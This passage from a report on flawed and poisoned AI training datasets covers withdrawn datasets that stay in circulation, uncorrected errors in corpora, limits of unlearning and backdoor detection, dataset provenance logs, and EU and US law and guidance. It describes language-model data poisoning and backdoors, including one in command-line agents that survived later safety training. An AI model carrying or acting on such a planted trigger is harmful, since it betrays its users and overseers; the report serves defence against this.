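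The dispute continued in June. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reported that another trade body, Digital Content Next, had sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and remove what it already had. By then, the News Media Alliance's entry in the registry covered more than 900 news websites. Skrenta declined to comment on the new letter. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, said the foundation was still refining the registry and helping to develop standards for websites to state how others may use their content.

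The publishers' criticism of the registry would also apply to a security notice. A developer given a list of websites needs to know whether to delete the pages, and from which releases. A registry of whole websites is also not precise enough for poisoning. If an attacker altered one page for a month, the list should name that page and the affected snapshot so that developers can keep the rest of the site.

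### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Even a complete withdrawal may have little effect once other people have built on a dataset. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examines what happened to two datasets after their makers took them down. DukeMTMC was video footage of people on Duke University's campus, made for testing software that tracks people across several cameras. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M had about 10 million pictures of faces. Both came out in 2016 and were withdrawn in April 2019, after critics pointed out that the people in them had not consented and that companies linked to mass surveillance were using them.

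For each dataset, the researchers collected about 1,400 papers that cited it or a well-known derivative, then read a fifth of them. In papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawals, they found 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives. Scaling these counts up to all the collected papers gives roughly 365 and 270 uses. The true numbers were probably higher, because the team did not have a complete list of derivatives.

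Of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC, 72 were through derived datasets, including 63 through DukeMTMC-ReID. That dataset contains images of people cropped from the original footage so that researchers could test whether software recognises the same person in different pictures. Taking down the original did not remove those cropped images.

Some of these researchers may have downloaded the data before April 2019 and published later, so the figures don't show how many people obtained it after the withdrawal. But the data was still easy to get. Peng and colleagues found MS-Celeb-1M on Academic Torrents and Archive.org, along with five derived datasets that contained its images. They could not find the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still had its images. Twenty GitHub repositories also offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

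The makers had given users little reason to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research ethics rules, but not through the dataset's official channels. After the datasets were removed, one dataset's website held only filler text and the other's address no longer worked. The official copies of the licences were also gone, so it was unclear what people could legally do with the remaining copies of the data.

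Peng and colleagues recommend that dataset makers state a withdrawal explicitly and try to make the notice visible wherever a copy or derivative is available. They also want conferences to make authors check whether their datasets have been withdrawn. These steps would take little effort, though the conference check would reach only people who publish papers. There is also a case for keeping withdrawn data. Peng and colleagues quote Crawford and Paglen, who argue that researchers need access to the datasets behind systems that affect everyday life. A maintainer could keep an old version available only to approved researchers.

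*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, and compared this with 21 in the earlier study. The drop may not be real, because the two studies counted differently. The later researchers searched Google for the dataset's name together with "GitHub", which would miss projects that used a derivative with a different name. The earlier 21 were specifically repositories that offered trained models.

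Developers may respond better to a warning about poisoning because they have a selfish reason to remove poisoned data. DukeMTMC still worked for anyone willing to risk criticism by using it after 2019. A warning only helps if it reaches the developers, though, and people using DukeMTMC-ReID might not have recognised a notice that named only the original dataset.

### Corrections that the copies leave out

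Datasets sometimes still contain an error even when its correction is public and easy to find. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for mistakes that official bodies had already corrected. The European Union, for instance, corrects its laws by publishing a separate notice, called a corrigendum, and leaves the original text online. The French version of one directive said employers must keep certain records for at least one year, but the corrected version says two years.

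Gracia searched for such errors in EurlexResources, a dataset of EU legal texts. Of the 2,082 corrections the search could test, 1,989 (95.5%) were missing, and the dataset still had the wrong text. In a random sample of 100, Gracia classed 46 as serious. Excluding changes to a law's scope, the most debatable category, would leave 20.

peS2o, a collection of research papers that forms part of AI2's Dolma corpus, contained about 12,200 retracted papers. In a checked sample of these papers, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the corpus. People had also copied incorrect passages from internet technical standards onto web pages. A sample of FineWeb contained 60 errors that the standards' editors had already confirmed, but it included a later page with the correct text for only two of them.

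These numbers call for some caution because a single AI model did the reading and classification, and one law student checked only a few examples. Gracia also co-founded the company that makes the measuring tool. However, the main finding about EU law is easy to explain, because EurlexResources collected the laws as first published and Gracia found no corrigenda in it.

Gracia suggests storing a link to the correction with each document. The makers of derived datasets could then remove, replace or label the faulty text. To see whether a label would help, Gracia showed five language models the wrong and corrected versions of 59 passages. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53.4% of the time, which is close to chance. When each version had a date and the newer one was marked as a corrigendum, they chose the corrected version 92.9% of the time. The four larger models were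 right at least 99% of the time.

That test was easy because the prompt practically gave the answer, so it doesn't show that a label in the training data would work as well. Gracia also found no evidence that models' wrong answers came from the datasets in the study. For poisoned pages, deletion is clearly safer than labelling, because nobody needs the text. Labels make more sense for an old law or a retracted paper, which someone may still want to read.

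### Repairing a trained model

A developer's cheapest option is to filter the corpus before the next training run. This leaves the current model unchanged until the new one replaces it. The poison could also affect the new model if the developer starts from the old model's parameters or trains the new one on text the old one generated.

Retraining from scratch on the cleaned corpus removes the influence of every record on the list, but it takes as much compute as the original run and leaves any undiscovered poison in place. Restarting from a saved intermediate version takes less compute in principle, but that version has to predate the first poisoned page. If 250 poisoned pages are spread at random through a run, the first appears on average 1/251 (about 0.4%) of the way through, so restarting before it saves almost nothing. Restarting could save a lot if the developer used the affected dataset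 only near the end of the run.

Unlearning means training the finished model a little further so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. One common method raises the model's error on those records while trying to preserve its performance on everything else. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) tested several methods on poisoned image classifiers and language models and found that they did not remove the poison's effects, even with a fairly large computing budget. Unlearning therefore isn't a dependable substitute for retraining, though it may reduce the harm.

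Developers also train most language models further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This training sometimes weakens a backdoor, but the one that Hu and colleagues planted in command-line agents survived it, so developers can't assume that later training will remove a backdoor.

Checking whether a repair has worked is also hard. Reese and colleagues describe two main ways to look for a backdoor in a finished model. One searches the model's parameters for statistical oddities, which is fast but works best on small models. The other works backwards from the model to find an input that triggers the bad behaviour. This second approach was arguably more successful in their programme, but it takes a lot of computing. They consider traditional detection methods infeasible for today's large language models because there are too many possible triggers.

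A good report about a corpus would make it much easier to check whether a model is affected. If the finder has the poisoned pages, the trigger is probably in them, and developers can test their models with it. They can also block inputs that contain the trigger until they have a clean replacement. A model that no longer reacts to the exact trigger might still react to a similar phrase, so the test is less conclusive than checking a software version number, but it is far better than searching for an unknown trigger.

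None of this repairs copies that other people have downloaded, so a developer who published the model's parameters has the same problem as the maintainer of the corpus. Anyone may have adapted the parameters and released the result under another name.

### Tracing where the data went

Before repairing anything, developers have to know whether they used the bad data. This is simplest to check if they recorded the exact version of every dataset when training started. Hugging Face's Git repositories give each revision its own identifier, and Gracia lists these identifiers so that others can check the same files.

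Older datasets often had nothing comparable. Peng and colleagues checked 38 datasets for a permanent identifier, and none had one. In 42 of 446 cases, the researchers could not tell which dataset a paper meant, or whether it had used one at all. They also knew of no systematic way to find a dataset's derivatives.

Software companies handle a similar problem with a bill of materials in a format that programs can read. A customer's scanner compares the listed components with public vulnerability records and reports any matches. The two main formats can now describe training data as well:

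- SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added a set of dataset fields in version 3.0 in 2024. They cover how someone collected and processed the data, its known biases, and whether it includes sensitive personal information. Another field can link a model to the data it was trained on.
- CycloneDX, from the security nonprofit OWASP, has been able to list datasets and machine-learning models as components since 2023. It can also record a component's ancestors, which would suit derived datasets.

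With such lists, a program could trace a model to a particular revision of FineWeb and from there to the faulty snapshot. The lists wouldn't show whether the 250 pages got through FineWeb's filters, so the program could only identify models that might be affected. Their developers would have to search the data to be sure.

Software suppliers use both formats widely, but few AI developers seem to publish lists that name exact dataset revisions. Companies that keep their training data secret are unlikely to start. They could still keep a private list and check it whenever a maintainer publishes a correction, which would protect their users without revealing their sources.

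A component list is only useful if the named version still contains the same files. Public transparency logs can help show whether it does. The best-known example is certificate transparency, which covers the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The organisations that issue certificates record them in public logs, and major browsers reject certificates without proof of logging. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested. The Go programming language has a similar log for software packages, and its tools check downloads against it by default.

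These logs combine the hashes of their entries in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the whole log. Changing any old entry would change that final hash, so the operator can't do it unnoticed. Checking one entry in a log of the 300,000 main files in a Common Crawl release would take at most 19 hashes, because 2^19 is the first power of two above 300,000.

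Carlini and colleagues suggested public logs for datasets in 2023, but no major training corpus appears to have one. A log could show exactly which files a maintainer had published and when they changed, though not whether a file is free of poison or who has downloaded it. If Common Crawl had kept one, publishers could have used it to check whether the files containing their articles had changed, instead of relying on the search index or a percentage in a lawyer's email.

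## What official guidance and law require

No law required LAION and Google's researchers to add hashes to their datasets; they did so because the people who found the vulnerability suggested it. Government agencies have since published advice on poisoned datasets, and the European Union has passed binding rules on software flaws and AI models. The EU rules mostly apply to companies that sell products, so they affect developers much more than the maintainers of free datasets.

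| Party | Binding rules | Official advice |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | No general duty to report a flaw; anti-hacking, privacy and abuse-image laws limit how to look for one | European authorities accept voluntary reports |
| Maintainer of a free dataset | Privacy law can require deletion of personal data; no specific duty to remove poisoned records | Publish hashes, recheck the content, certify that the data is clean |
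| Host | EU law requires a way to report illegal content | Little that is specific to hosts |
| Developer | In the EU, a public summary of training data and reports of exploited flaws in products; protection against poisoning in high-risk systems from December 2027 | Check hashes, vet outside data, ask suppliers for certification |

### Advice from the security agencies

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on training data, *AI Data Security* (2025), with two other US agencies, CISA and the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is advice, and the NSA (2025) only "encouraged" organisations to follow it in its press release. *AI Data Security* draws heavily on the study by Carlini and colleagues and divides web datasets into three types.

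Curated datasets, such as LAION-2B and COYO-700M, are lists of links whose domains may expire. The agencies ask maintainers to attach a hash to each item, revisit the links periodically, and remove or flag anything that has changed. They ask users to check the hashes and discard whatever fails. The agencies don't mention how much data this discards, which for CC3M was about two thirds of the dataset.

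Collected datasets, such as Wikipedia's dumps, can capture bad edits. The agencies recommend the fixes Carlini and colleagues proposed, which are to copy articles in random order or to give editors time to review changes before release. They also say users should rely only on snapshots "verified by a trusted party", but don't say who that might be.

The agencies suggest trusting web-crawled content only if it appears on many sites. They advise organisations that can't check the data themselves to avoid web crawls until someone builds "some sort of trust infrastructure". Taken literally, this would rule out Common Crawl for most universities and small companies. It might even exclude everyone, since Reese and colleagues doubt that any single organisation can vet all the public data it uses.

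Some of the guidance is also less reliable than its official status suggests. It puts the price of an effective attack at $60 in some cases, but Carlini and colleagues never demonstrated one that cheap. It recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean data did not raise the number of poisoned documents an attacker needed. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, adding clean examples even made a backdoor work that had previously failed.

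Dataset and model suppliers are also supposed to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. This certification would be more useful if there were a public register of compromised records to check against.

The guidance lists no channel specifically for reporting a flawed dataset, though its contacts include an Australian line for cyber security incidents and vulnerabilities in general. It tells users not to store suspicious data but does not ask them to warn the maintainer. A developer could therefore follow all of this advice while the bad records remain in other users' copies.

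The US standards institute NIST published a new edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. The agencies' guidance two months later still cited the previous edition. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life they target. For generative AI, it treats data poisoning as a supply-chain attack. The taxonomy gives finders and maintainers a shared vocabulary, but it is voluntary and doesn't set out a procedure for reporting vulnerabilities.

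### Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is binding. It covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network and that someone supplies commercially in the EU. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

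1. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem.
2. It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident.

The reports go through a single online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. An embargo doesn't remove the duty to report, but the national team can delay sharing a report with other countries while a coordinated disclosure is under way.

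These duties begin only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in someone's system without permission. For example, according to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a manufacturer does not have to notify the authorities of a flaw that ethical hackers find and report before anyone has abused it. Even if a dataset were a product, the expired-domain flaw would probably not have qualified, because the finders saw no sign of a real attack.

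Voluntary reporting is more promising for corpora. Anyone may tell a national response team or ENISA about a vulnerability in a product, or about a "cyber threat" that could affect a product's risk. A finder could argue that poisoned pages in a popular corpus are such a threat to products built on it. The authorities must keep the information confidential, but they may deal with mandatory reports first, and they have no list of who trained on the corpus.

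The Act has lighter rules for open-source software stewards. These are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturer. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in development. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for developing the software. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking these rules.

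Official pages are unclear about when stewards must start reporting. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) tells "all entities" to report now, and ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) lists stewards alongside manufacturers. But ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says stewards will use the platform "once applicable". The Act sets no early start date for its article on stewards, so their duties most likely begin on 11 December 2027.

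### Whether a dataset counts as a product

A free dataset almost certainly falls outside the Act. The Act defines software as "computer code", and Common Crawl's pages and LAION's list of links are data. The preamble mentions openly shared "software and data", but the definition of a product includes only software and hardware. Even if a dataset counted as a product, a maintainer who gave it away without earning money from it would normally not be supplying it commercially. A loading script included with the dataset is code, but the same commercial test applies to it.

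A downloader such as img2dataset is clearly software. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidance, free software is generally not on the market unless someone charges for it or otherwise earns money through it. Only organisations can be stewards, so an individual who maintains a free tool is not one. The maintainer of img2dataset therefore probably has no duties under the Act. A company that built the tool into a paid product would have to check that it was secure, but one that only used it to collect training data would not be putting it into a product.

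Hosting open-source software on a public repository doesn't by itself make a platform responsible for it under the Act. But Hugging Face also publishes its own open-source software, and might be a steward or manufacturer for some of it.

Whether a model counts as a product depends on how people use it. The European Commission says that standalone online services are not products, which would exclude a chatbot available only through a website. If the developer also offers a phone app that can't work without the model, the app is a product, and the model's servers may count as part of it. A downloadable model is harder to classify, because its parameters are numbers and not obviously computer code. Orrick notes that the Commission may cover the overlap with the AI Act in later guidance.

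From December 2027, the Act will require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product to tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. Corpus maintainers need the same reports from developers, but the Act defines a component as software or hardware, so a developer who finds poisoned pages in FineWeb has no equivalent duty to report them.

Maintainers have duties when the flaw involves personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that must erase personal data it has published must also take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data that the person concerned wants links and copies removed. This is the closest thing to a legal duty to pass corrections on to downstream users. It has exceptions, including for some research, and "reasonable steps" may require little of a maintainer who doesn't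 know who has the data.

The Digital Services Act requires hosts that serve EU users to let people report illegal content. That helps with abuse images, but poisoned text is often legal to publish, so a host that leaves it online may be ignoring good advice without breaking the law.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to have appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which is the manipulation of their training data. Developers choose the measures, so the Act doesn't specifically require hash checks or corrections to old datasets.

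The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that delays these rules, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late.

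From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A developer can break the ban unintentionally if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists "data cleaning" among the possible safeguards. This gives developers of image generators a legal reason to use cleaned datasets such as Re-LAION-5B, although they may choose other safeguards instead.

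The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but the later dates for high-risk systems probably delay this duty in practice. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Finding 250 poisoned pages before they cause harm would not count, so the AI Act, like the Cyber Resilience Act, doesn't require the early warning that would be most useful.

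Article 53 may be the most useful provision for finders. It requires developers of general-purpose models, including open models, to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. The Commission's template asks developers to name large public datasets, so a finder could search the summaries for Common Crawl or FineWeb and contact the companies that list them.

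The template counts a public dataset as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data the developer used for a given type of content, such as text. Developers need only describe smaller datasets in general terms. English Wikipedia supplied 1.5% of the Pile, so a developer who assembled a similar mixture from separate public datasets might not have to name it. The summary also doesn't list individual pages, so each developer still has to search its own data.

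California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026, also covers training data. Like Article 53 of the EU AI Act, it requires developers to disclose information about their data but not to repair it. A developer that trains on a corpus containing poisoned pages can comply with both laws by accurately naming the corpus.

### Legal risks for finders

Finders face very different legal risks depending on how they work. Someone can search a public corpus for poisoned text without breaking into any system. Carlini and colleagues bought their domains legally and recorded requests to their own servers. Truffle Security took a greater risk by using other people's credentials to check whether they worked.

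In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to prosecute good-faith security research, meaning work intended to find or fix a flaw while avoiding harm. Truffle Security's decision not to open the records would help it show good faith. But the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, prevent an account's owner from suing, or apply in other countries.

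Legal protection for security researchers in Europe varies by country. EU cybersecurity law encourages governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting these researchers but doesn't require them to. Belgium protects researchers who meet certain conditions, including reporting promptly and doing no more than necessary to confirm the flaw. Companies' safe harbours cover only their own systems.

Looking at the data can also be legally risky. Possessing abuse images is a crime in many countries, even for researchers, which is one reason to work from hashes. A European team that downloaded the passports and CVs in CommonPool would be processing personal data, so it would need a legal basis under the GDPR and a secure way to store the files.

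Under the Cyber Resilience Act, reporting a vulnerability does not by itself increase the finder's liability. This does not excuse anything illegal the finder did to discover the flaw.
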